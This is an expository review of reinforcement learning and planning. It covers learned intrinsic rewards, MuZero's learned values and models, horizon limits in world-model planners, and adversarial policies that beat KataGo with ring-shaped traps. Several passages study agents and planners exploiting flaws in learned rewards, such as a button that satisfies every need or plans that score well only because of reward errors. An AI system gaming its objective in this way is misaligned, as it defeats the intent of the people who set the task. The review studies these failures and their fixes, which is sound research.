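Later researchers mostly applied the idea to agents that learn a policy and don't search. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) introduced LIRPG, which trains a policy and an internal reward together. The policy learns from the score plus the internal reward. The program then calculates how a small change in the internal reward would have altered the policy's latest update, and adjusts the internal reward in the direction that increases the actual score. LIRPG differs from PGRD in sending this gradient back through a step of learning instead of a search.

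The Atari experiments compared LIRPG with the same learning agent without an internal reward, and also included a fixed bonus for staying alive. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that LIRPG learns faster and performs better on Atari games and simulated robots, but needs careful tuning.

Other work has tried to make what is learned more general. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that in 2020 Zheng and colleagues trained internal rewards over many agent lifetimes and found that these rewards also helped other kinds of agents. Oh and colleagues learned the update rule itself. One rule they learned on toy tasks also worked in Atari, and a later one outperformed existing rules there.

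Unlike potential-based shaping, these methods don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed methods that change an added reward during training. None of them both chose the reward by its measured effect on performance and left the best policy exactly unchanged. Bahrpeyma presents this as a gap in the reviewed work, since nothing in theory rules out doing both. A program could, for instance, learn only a potential. For a short search, though, that would be another way of learning a leaf evaluation, and it would lose the preferences between paths that helped in the marble maze.

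Metoyer tested whether a reward chosen for its results would still work outside the tasks used to select it. The experiments used small grid worlds with keys and doors, and agents that learned but did not search. Each candidate reward function rewarded the agent for satisfying four "needs": seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something and operating a door. Twelve numbers defined these rewards, and an evolutionary search compared different settings of them.

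The best reward from this search also helped in a third task that was not used to select it. Metoyer measured success averaged over all of training, which was 0.457 with the selected reward and 0.004 with the task's own reward alone. A hand-designed reward specific to the right key and door reached 0.768, so rewarding general events helped, but less than using knowledge of the task.

Metoyer then added an action that satisfied all four needs. On one of the original tasks, the average success of newly trained agents fell from 0.829 to 0.136, compared with 0.286 for agents with no internal reward. With the selected reward, three of the needs never returned within an episode, so once an agent had pressed the button, it received no further reward for picking up the key or opening the door. The selection process didn't penalize this weakness because the tasks it used didn't include the added action.

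### Searching harder against a learned reward

A planner can find such weaknesses without a special button, because it compares many possible plans and favours those with the highest predicted reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this in simulated robots, using a reward that a network learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips.

The planner, whose tasks included opening a drawer, started from a policy that imitated successful demonstrations. At every step it made 256 noisy variations of that policy's next 20 actions, simulated them exactly, and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward. The weights were fairly even in a "gentle" search, while a "hard" search put almost all the weight on the plan with the highest predicted reward.

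| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated policy without search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search with a reward from 300 human comparisons | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search with the same learned reward | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The failure came from the learned reward, because the simulator was exact and hard search worked well with the true reward. Yet the learned reward matched 97% of the human judgements held out for testing. In the recorded failure, the robot pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

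Accuracy on the test pairs was a poor guide to how well a learned reward would rank the planner's 256 plans, because those plans were small variations on one policy and many were more alike than the clips people had judged. Another learned reward for the drawer ranked 88% of its test pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return across the planner's plans was only 0.07.

Bakshi and Bose also derived how much damage such errors can do. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward's error across N plans. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the k plans with the highest predicted return, the predicted improvement can differ from the true one by up to

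σ √(N/k − 1)

The limit is 1.7σ for the best 64 of 256 plans and 16σ for the single best plan. If the predicted returns follow a normal distribution, the best of 256 is only about 2.8 standard deviations above their mean, so choosing it is guaranteed to bring an improvement only if σ is less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the predicted returns. This is a worst case, and hard search did help in one of the tasks, which was to open a window.

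Learned rewards can also make distant goals easier to reach. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines planners that use a learned model of the world. With the original planning objective, success fell from 94% to 26% when the goals were moved four times further away. With a learned estimate of the goal's reachability, success at the longer distance rose to 98%. For another trained model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, success was only 34% with the same kind of estimate and 70% with a simpler measure based on position.

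PGRD-DL has an advantage over the reward from human comparisons because it trains the bonus on the results of the search that will use it. Bakshi and Bose tested a partial version of this by replacing half of 500 computer-generated comparisons with comparisons of the planner's own attempts to open the drawer. The true return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also trained five networks and subtracted a penalty wherever the networks disagreed, the return rose to 975, above the 898 of the policy without search.

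## MuZero and other planners that put a learned value at the end of a short search

Guo and colleagues made up for UCT's short lookahead by changing the reward. A more common remedy is to keep the objective reward and learn a value function for the leaves of the search, which has the same effect as a form of shaping. A short search can then avoid a fall far beyond its last simulated step, if the learned value of the last state reflects the fall.

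### How a penalty spreads back through the values

Temporal-difference learning can train such a function from experience. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, the method changes its estimate V(s) by

α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target r + γV(s′).

In this example, five states lie in a row. An agent that enters state 1 passes through all five and then falls, which brings a reward of −1. All other rewards and all initial estimates are zero, and γ is 0.9. With α = 1, each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

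| Type of update | Passes completed | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One-step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1 |
| One-step | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 |
| One-step | 5 | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Three-step | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Three-step | 2 | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 |

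On the first pass, the agent moves from state 4 to state 5 before it has ever fallen. The estimate for state 5 is still zero, so the estimate for state 4 doesn't change. Each pass moves the penalty back only one state.

A multi-step update waits for n real rewards before it uses an estimate. Its target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n V(s_n)

With n = 3, the targets for states 3, 4 and 5 include the fall on the first pass, and the second pass corrects states 1 and 2. But a longer target also includes more of the agent's bad luck and experimental mistakes. Because of this noise, α is usually well below 1, which slows the spread further. At α = 0.5, one-step updates first change state 1's estimate on the fifth pass, to −0.02 instead of −0.66.

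The states in this chain are dead ends, so the agent has to turn away before it enters state 1. After k passes of one-step updates with α = 1, a search of H steps can detect a fall up to H + k steps away, instead of only H, but a fall has to happen before the values can be learned from it.

### MuZero's loop

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a learned value with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, came from the company DeepMind. It receives neither the rules of a board game nor a copy of the Atari emulator to plan with. Its network has three parts:

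- The first turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is a grid of numbers.
- The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

Nothing requires the hidden state to resemble the screen. Training only requires that the predicted rewards, values and policies be right. The program then repeats the following loop:

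1. For each decision in Atari, the search runs 50 simulations from the current hidden state. Each simulation follows the tree until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried there.
2. The network predicts the reward and hidden state that follow, and the value of that state serves as the leaf evaluation. There is no random playout. The search updates the average return of every action along the path.
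3. The agent picks an action at random, favouring those that the search visited most often, and the program records what happens.
4. For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model for five steps along the actions the agent really took. It adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted policy matches the search's visit counts, and the predicted value moves towards a multi-step target.

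In Atari, the target in the fourth step consists of ten real rewards plus the discounted value that the search computed for the state ten steps later. A penalty can therefore move back at least ten steps in one pass, and further if that later search finds it. The discount factor is 0.997 per decision, and a decision lasts four frames. A reward about 15 seconds away still has half its weight, whereas Guo and colleagues' search looked ahead 1.7 seconds.

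The policy determines which actions the search examines. With only a few dozen simulations, the selection rule is very nearly

Q(s, a) + 1.25 P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P is the policy's probability for the action, and N counts visits. After 49 visits to a state, an untried action with a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of about 4.4. One with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.09, so the search will probably ignore it.

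MuZero's search also gets no signal that a simulated game has ended, so it may continue past the end. Training treats the final state as repeating forever, so the network has to learn that nothing more can happen there.

MuZero's results varied by game. In Ms. Pac-Man, it averaged 243,401 points, against 42,282 for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without search. In Q*Bert, MuZero scored 72,276 and R2D2 scored 408,850. Rewards are hard to reach in Montezuma's Revenge, and value learning cannot pass a reward back to earlier states until the agent has reached it. MuZero scored 0 in that game, and human players scored 4,753.

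MuZero scored higher than Guo and colleagues' agent in the first two games, but it trained on 20 billion frames per game, so the scores are weak evidence about how the two methods compare. A fairer test in Ms. Pac-Man replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning without search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning agent improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

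### Where the foresight is stored

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well when it chose moves from its policy alone, without searching. Scores rose only slightly with more simulations per decision and levelled off at about 100 simulations. In Go, however, the program kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training.

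In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched the search off at different points to find out what it contributes. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero; Minipacman, a small maze game; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; 9 × 9 Go; and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. They scored results on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

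| Search used to compute training targets | Search used to act during training | Search used to act in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Full | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Full | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Full | Full | 100% |

An agent that searched during training but not during testing kept about 90% of the full score. By then, most of the foresight was in the network's weights, so the policy could use it without simulating anything. Search had contributed to that foresight by providing better training targets and by leading the agent into more useful situations. Searching during the test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

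The researchers also limited the tree's depth to one, two, three or five steps during training, with the same number of simulations, and tested the resulting policy without search. In most tasks the depth made little difference. Deeper trees helped in Ms. Pac-Man, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but hurt performance in Minipacman. Even in Sokoban and Go, a depth of two gave reasonable results. This may be because, as in the chain of five states, training repeats the process, so a shallow search with values at its leaves needs to carry a consequence back only a little way each time.

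The learned value is reliable only in the kinds of situations that training covered. In another test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Scores collapsed, even when the exact simulator replaced the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each action once. Choosing the action with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy.

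This probably happened because the values were wrong for actions the agent rarely took. A search that tries every action will eventually find one whose result the network overvalues. Strong Go programs make similar errors. KataGo, for example, fails to recognize that some encircled groups are lost.

Searching with an exact simulator did not make up for missing experience either. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the simulator helped somewhat, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new mazes.

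### Which value to learn from

After a search, the program has both the network's original estimate for each state near the root and an improved estimate that takes deeper states into account. Efroni and colleagues proved that learning from the original estimate can make the values worse. They considered a program that chooses its action with an H-step search but updates its values with an ordinary m-step target, which ends in the original stored estimate.

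A version of their example with γ = 0.9, H = 2 and m = 1 has a fork. Going up gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the fork's value is 10. Going right gives a reward of 1.9 once and nothing afterwards. The stored estimate is −10 for the state on the right, whose true value is 0, and 0 for every other state.

The two-step search gives going up a total of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Going right also totals 1.9, because the search finds that the agent can move on from the badly rated state to one with an estimate of 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going right. The ordinary target for the fork uses the stored estimate of −10:

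1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1

The update increased the error in the fork's estimate from 10 to 17.1. The search had already computed that the state on the right was worth 0, but the update did not use this result. Using the search's value gives a target of 1.9 and reduces the error to 8.1.

In general, the ordinary update can multiply the largest error by as much as γ^m + γ^H, which is 1.71 in the example. If the update uses the search's values instead, and the starting estimates meet a certain condition, each round multiplies that error by at most γ^H, or 0.81. Efroni and colleagues therefore recommend using the search's values as standard practice. TDLeaf(λ), a 1999 method that the chess program Giraffe later used, already did this.

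MuZero's usual Atari targets also end in a value from a search. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, departs from the advice because its value targets end in a network estimate five steps later. It reruns the searches on old recordings with the latest network, but only to get fresh policy targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues nevertheless report a median score of 731% of the human level from 200 million frames per game, against 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of play. The theorem describes a worst case, and the riskier update did not prevent good results here.

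### Why looking further ahead can hurt

UCT had an exact model in chess and Atari, so its mistakes came from cutting off the search and averaging. A learned model adds errors that compound, because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If every prediction has a 2% chance of a serious error, about 90% of five-step paths will avoid one, but only 67% of twenty-step paths will.

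The planner makes this worse because it picks the path with the highest predicted return, which favours plans that look better than they are because of errors, as happened in Bakshi and Bose's robot tests. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the total error of a twenty-step plan has twice the standard deviation of a five-step plan's. When the plans are equally good, the planner therefore overestimates the return of the one it picks by twice as much.

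When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents run 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. In the new Minipacman mazes, scores began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the exact simulator. The exact simulator delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, so errors in the model evidently mattered, and so did errors in the values and policy.

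*HaM-World* (2026) reports a test of planning depth on simulated bodies. The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 128 random action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned value at the end, and draws new sequences around the best 16. It repeats this six times, executes the first action, and plans again. During training it planned six steps ahead. The researchers then changed only the depth and kept the trained weights fixed.

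| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return | Return at 20 steps | Growth in prediction error from 5 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 steps | 61.7 | 5.6 times |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 steps | 168.1 | 5.0 times |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 steps | 126.0 | 6.0 times |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 steps | 36.0 | 8.1 times |

The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps in all four tasks. At 20 steps, the return was lower than at 6 in three of them, and planning took more than three times as long. The return fell by 86% in Finger Spin, where the prediction error grew fastest.

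According to *HaM-World*, repeated prediction can fail because the imagined states may become so similar that different plans look the same, or because they may move outside the region that training covered, where the predicted rewards and values are unreliable. The sweep doesn't separate these failures from a simpler cause, too few samples. The planner drew 128 sequences at every depth, which cover a much smaller share of the possible twenty-step plans than of the six-step ones. Repeating the sweep with the exact simulator would have shown how much of the loss came from the model.

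### Goals beyond the last imagined step

A longer search helps less when the leaf values are already good. Many robot planners use no learned value. Instead, they score each plan by how closely its predicted states resemble a supplied picture of the goal, and this resemblance serves as the leaf evaluation.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested such planners on sixteen tasks for a simulated robot arm. An expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish a task, but the planner predicted only five steps ahead. To check whether poor predictions were limiting the planner, the researchers replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. With the simulator, the success rate was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned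 model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped there.

The score is reliable only if good actions always bring the robot closer to the goal. But grasping an object may first require moving the gripper away to get into position, so a five-step plan that begins this detour scores worse than one that reaches straight for the target. Other plans end at nearly the same distance from the goal, so the planner has little basis for choosing among them.

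Longer plans did help. The next table gives the success rates with the learned model when the robot replanned after observing the real outcome of each step.

| Steps imagined | Target | Computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finished task | Standard | 30% |
| 30 | Finished task | Standard | 47% |
| 30 | Finished task | Six times more | 52% |
| 5 | Expert's state five steps ahead | Standard | 76% |

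Nearby targets worked best, but they came from an expert's recording of the same episode, which a robot with a new task would not have. A model with 81 times as many parameters predicted better but could not rank actions for targets any further away.

The TwoRoom studies found a similar failure and fixed it without lengthening the plans. In TwoRoom, the agent is a point that moves around a flat arena, which a wall with a single door divides into two rooms. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) retrained LeWorldModel, a world model that turns each image of the arena into 192 numbers. The planner imagined 25 steps ahead and chose actions to minimise the squared distance between the numbers for the last imagined state and those for the goal image. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

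Prediction error does not seem to explain the failures at distant goals. When Singh compared three checkpoints, or saved sets of trained weights, the least accurate one did best at distant goals, reaching 80% of them. The follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, ran the 26% checkpoint's model forward along recorded actions. After 75 steps, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

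The distance measure was at fault. It rose with the true distance for nearby points, levelled off at about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from the goal could therefore lower its score by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the agent ended up further from the goal than it started.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* tried two replacements without changing the model or the 25-step plans. One used a linear formula to read the agent's position from the 192 numbers and then measured ordinary distance, which raised success at 100 steps from 26% to 88%. The other raised success to 98% by using a small network to estimate how many steps separate two states. The network was trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, labelled with the number of steps between them.

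The estimate works as a value function because, if every step gives a reward of -1 and an episode ends at the goal, the return is minus the number of steps. The estimate also reflects the wall, because the recorded agents had to go through the door. For pairs of points equally far apart, the estimate was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the original measure was 4% lower, and distance between positions can't reflect the wall.

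In both TwoRoom and the robot tasks, the planner failed because its score could not rank states still far from the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues moved the end of the plan closer to the goal, while the TwoRoom study improved the score, and neither tried the other's approach. A longer plan might well have helped in TwoRoom, because the predictions stayed accurate. Whether a steps-to-reach estimate would work as well for a robot arm is less clear, because TwoRoom is one small environment with simple movement and no chance events. Each result comes from 50 attempts with a model trained only once.

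### Scoring states that only the model produces

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* repeated the test on another checkpoint, the weights released by LeWorldModel's original developers, and the learned estimate did much worse.

| Measurement | Singh's checkpoint | Developers' checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error (1 = assuming nothing moves) | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Average error of the steps estimate on real states | 12.5 steps | 10.4 steps |
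| The same estimate on imagined states | 12.9 steps | 18.0 steps |
| Error on imagined states after training on both kinds | – | 8.2 steps |
| Distant goals reached with the original measure | 26% | 14% |
| With distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| With the steps estimate | 98% | 34% |

The network that estimates steps was trained on real frames, but during planning it scores imagined ones. With Singh's checkpoint, the imagined frames were nearly the same as real ones. The developers' model drifted further from real states, and the network's errors grew by 74%. The linear formula for position was less sensitive to this drift.

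The paper concludes that a planner's learned score must be trained on the states the planner will evaluate. Its results suggest this is necessary but not always enough. The 34% result came from an estimate that had already been trained on imagined states. Its average error on those states was 8.2 steps, smaller than the 12.9 steps on Singh's checkpoint, where the planner reached 98% of the goals.

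One possible reason is that the imagined states in training followed recorded actions. For every plan, the planner compares 9,000 action sequences of its own, 300 in each of 30 rounds. It can find the few whose final states the network rates far too highly, and an average error over recorded actions wouldn't reveal them.

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, had described the same problem for rewards. In a simple video game called Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting it anywhere else. The model predicts each pixel from a small area around it in the previous image. If that area is too small to include both the bullet and the top of the target, the model can't predict the explosion correctly and produces an image that never occurs in the game.

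A reward function that is perfect for the real game awards points when the image contains an explosion of the right shape. The distorted image contains none, so a planner that uses this function gets no reward for shooting. No amount of data from the real game determines what reward the distorted image should have, because the image never appears there.

Talvitie's solution runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions. It then trains the reward function to give each of the model's states the reward that the game really paid at that step. Let s_t be the real state at step t, z_t the model's state and a_t the action. Over T steps, the average error in the predicted return is at most the sum of

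γ^(t−1) × the average of | real reward for (s_t, a_t) − predicted reward for (z_t, a_t) |

for t from 1 to T. Nothing in this formula requires z_t to look like s_t. A model that draws the wrong explosion can still support good plans if the reward function has learned what that drawing stands for.

In the experiments, the planner tried each action with 50 random continuations of 20 steps. When the model's input covered too small an area, planning failed with the perfect reward function and went poorly with one trained on real images. With a reward function trained on the model's own images, the planner did about as well as with a perfect model. This result also required training the model to correct for its own errors by predicting the next real image from images it had generated.

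The bound holds for games without chance events and for continuations that don't depend on what the planner observes along the way, such as random ones. Talvitie's planner only averaged random continuations, while the TwoRoom planner optimised whole sequences and so had many more opportunities to exploit a scoring error. That difference may explain why training on imagined states solved the problem in Shooter but not on the second TwoRoom checkpoint.

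MuZero includes a version of this remedy, because it trains its rewards and values on hidden states that its own model produced. But this training covers only five steps at a time, and only actions the agent actually took. Hamrick and colleagues point out that the policy keeps MuZero's search close to those actions. The policy doesn't guide breadth-first search, and its scores fell sharply.

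## KataGo and the encircled groups it fails to see as lost

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, searches with a learned policy and a learned value, much as MuZero does, but it simulates moves with the exact rules of the game. Its mistakes must therefore come from the network's estimates or from the limits of the search. It is far stronger than any human player, yet a program that plays like a beginner can beat it by steering the game towards one kind of position.

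### A ring of stones

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more territory than the other.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a paper on language models that play Go, defines a group as stones of one colour that connect along the lines, and the group's liberties as the empty points next to it. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

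A group can form a closed ring around enemy stones. If more enemy stones surround the ring from outside, its owner must break out or capture some of the enemy stones before the opponent fills the ring's last liberty.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to set up such races. The attacker's network started with random weights and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with weak versions. Whenever the attacker's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took the move from KataGo's network. An early attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass too soon. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which discovered the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

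In one of its games, KataGo's predicted chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small block of stones that looked dead, and KataGo enclosed it in a ring of stones. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded that ring. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but after that it was lost.

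KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The prediction can also swing sharply. In a game on the researchers' web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272, just before the capture.

The next table shows how the attacker fared as KataGo searched more. A visit is one pass down the search tree. The attacker always used 600 visits per move.

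| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but both rates are clearly below 97%.

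The attacker plays badly and beats KataGo only because it has learned KataGo's weakness. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server the attacker ranked at about the level of a beginner.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program on that server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

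The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* attributes this to overfitting. In this player's view, all these programs misjudge the same final positions, but the attacker's play is fitted to KataGo's habits and leaves weaknesses that KataGo happens not to exploit.

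### Why more search repairs so little

A leaf evaluation is supposed to help the search avoid losses beyond its last step, but here it steers the search away from preventing one. As long as the network evaluates the ring as safe, a move that rescues it appears to gain nothing, so a move worth a few points elsewhere scores higher.

The policy adds to the problem because it can give a low probability both to the rescue and to the opponent's moves that fill the ring's liberties, since these look like wasted turns. Most of the extra visits then go to lines in which both sides play elsewhere. A clear warning appears only when a simulated line comes close to the capture, and averaging then dilutes it, as it did with traps in chess.

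A game on the page *Positional adversarial training* shows how far a search must look ahead to see the capture. KataGo, with 65,536 visits per move, had its last chance to save the ring at move 210. The attacker then played four more stones, at moves 211, 213, 215 and 217, and the last one captured the ring.

Suppose the search gives the right attacking move 5% of its visits on each of those four turns, whatever KataGo plays in between. One visit in 160,000 would then reach the capture, an average of less than one in the whole search. If the attacker needed a fifth stone, the figure would be one in 3.2 million. A real search shifts its visits towards the capture, but only after it finds signs of it.

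Wang and colleagues measured this distance in two sets of 25 games that KataGo lost. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when it used 1,600 visits per move, and 8.4 moves after when it used 10 million. The attacker probably learned to set deeper traps while training against stronger searches, although shallower traps would also have been less likely to succeed against 10 million visits.

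The researchers then let KataGo search longer in positions where it had gone wrong. Ten positions came from games it had lost using 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. Another five came from games it had lost using a million visits, and in these it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits. The second set was bound to be harder, because a large search had already failed there. More search therefore removes many of the mistakes, but an attacker can look for those that remain.

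### Three defences and their costs

Wu had already addressed another kind of delayed loss in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and the result depends on what lies at the far end. Networks predict ladders poorly, but each side has only one sensible move at a time, so a conventional routine can compute the result. KataGo's network receives that result as an input.

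Races around a ring have far more variations. The outcome can depend on the liberties of several groups, which liberties they share, and the size of their eyes (empty points a group encloses). A hand-written routine would be much harder to build, so attempts to fix the problem have mostly relied on training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

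The first defense was Wu's own. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's practice games have started from hand-picked positions with rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, but further training produced new attackers that worked. One of them won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 27% when it used 65,536.

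Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training data, and by May 2024 the same attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that made larger rings and won 75% of its games. They started from an older attacker, and the training took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's network.

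The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker always found another version of the ring.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, which means each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move, but it also lost to the ring attack.

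The longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), gives the win rate of a ring attacker trained against each network. The network in the first row lost 27% of games to the attacker trained against it, but lost 35% at 65,536 visits to the attacker trained against the May 2024 version.

| Network | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
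| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Sixteen times as much search lowered the attacker's win rate in all three cases that have a figure for both amounts of search, but KataGo remained vulnerable. It needed more extra search to overcome these attackers than to overcome a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. But an amateur could almost always defend by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring was captured.

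The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the final defended one in 66% of games. The defence also didn't prepare KataGo well for attackers outside the sequence. The researchers trained one such attacker separately, using about 5% as much computation as the defence, and it won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so a moderate amount of search was enough to defend against this attacker.

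Wu's account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* fits these results. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved because some unusual combination of features can still cause a mistake. KataGo's high success rate on known positions therefore offers limited protection against an opponent trained to find the exceptions.

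KataGo has continued to change since those tests. According to its training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and a new, very strong network joined the training run in April 2026. The project released transformer networks in summer 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. It gives no results for rings, and nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained attacker.

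### A distant capture or a misjudged shape

KataGo may miss the capture because it is too many moves ahead for its search to reach, which is known in chess programs as the horizon effect. Or its network may never have learned to evaluate a group that forms a loop, in which case it would misjudge the group at any distance from capture.

Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring of stones and broke the ring by changing or moving one or two stones. This didn't affect the liberties, the safety of any group or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many KataGo networks, run without search, evaluated the two boards very differently. The danger was equally far away on both boards, so distance can't explain the difference.

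The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on such pairs. The activity differed most in a few channels of the 26th layer, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels. This suggests that the error shows up in those channels, though it may begin in an earlier layer.

Wu hypothesizes that the network adds up liberties by passing information along connected stones. This gives the right total for a group with separate branches. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, causing the network to count the same liberties again. After a second lap, the network might treat a ring with three liberties as if it had six, and so evaluate it as safe.

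The simplest form of this idea has a difficulty, because KataGo also receives liberty counts from a conventional routine, so the network need not work out every total for itself. It may still combine the information wrongly when it estimates who will win the race. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a broader explanation that includes eyes. A common rule of thumb treats an eye as false, and therefore no lasting protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the whole group alive.

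Wu's reply in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* suggests that distance matters too. The reply concerns the "gift" attack, a different weakness that Tseng and colleagues found, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from taking one back. Wu says that this involves no horizon effect, because the network misses something only two or three moves ahead, and that search therefore fixes this mistake more easily than it fixes rings. The results are consistent with this. The gift attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits but held up less well than the ring attackers when KataGo searched more.

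The evidence suggests that the blunder originates in a fault in the network, and that the distance to the capture determines how much search is needed to correct the error. A network that judged rings properly could indicate the danger long before the capture. If the capture were only two or three moves away, a moderate search could often make up for the network's error.

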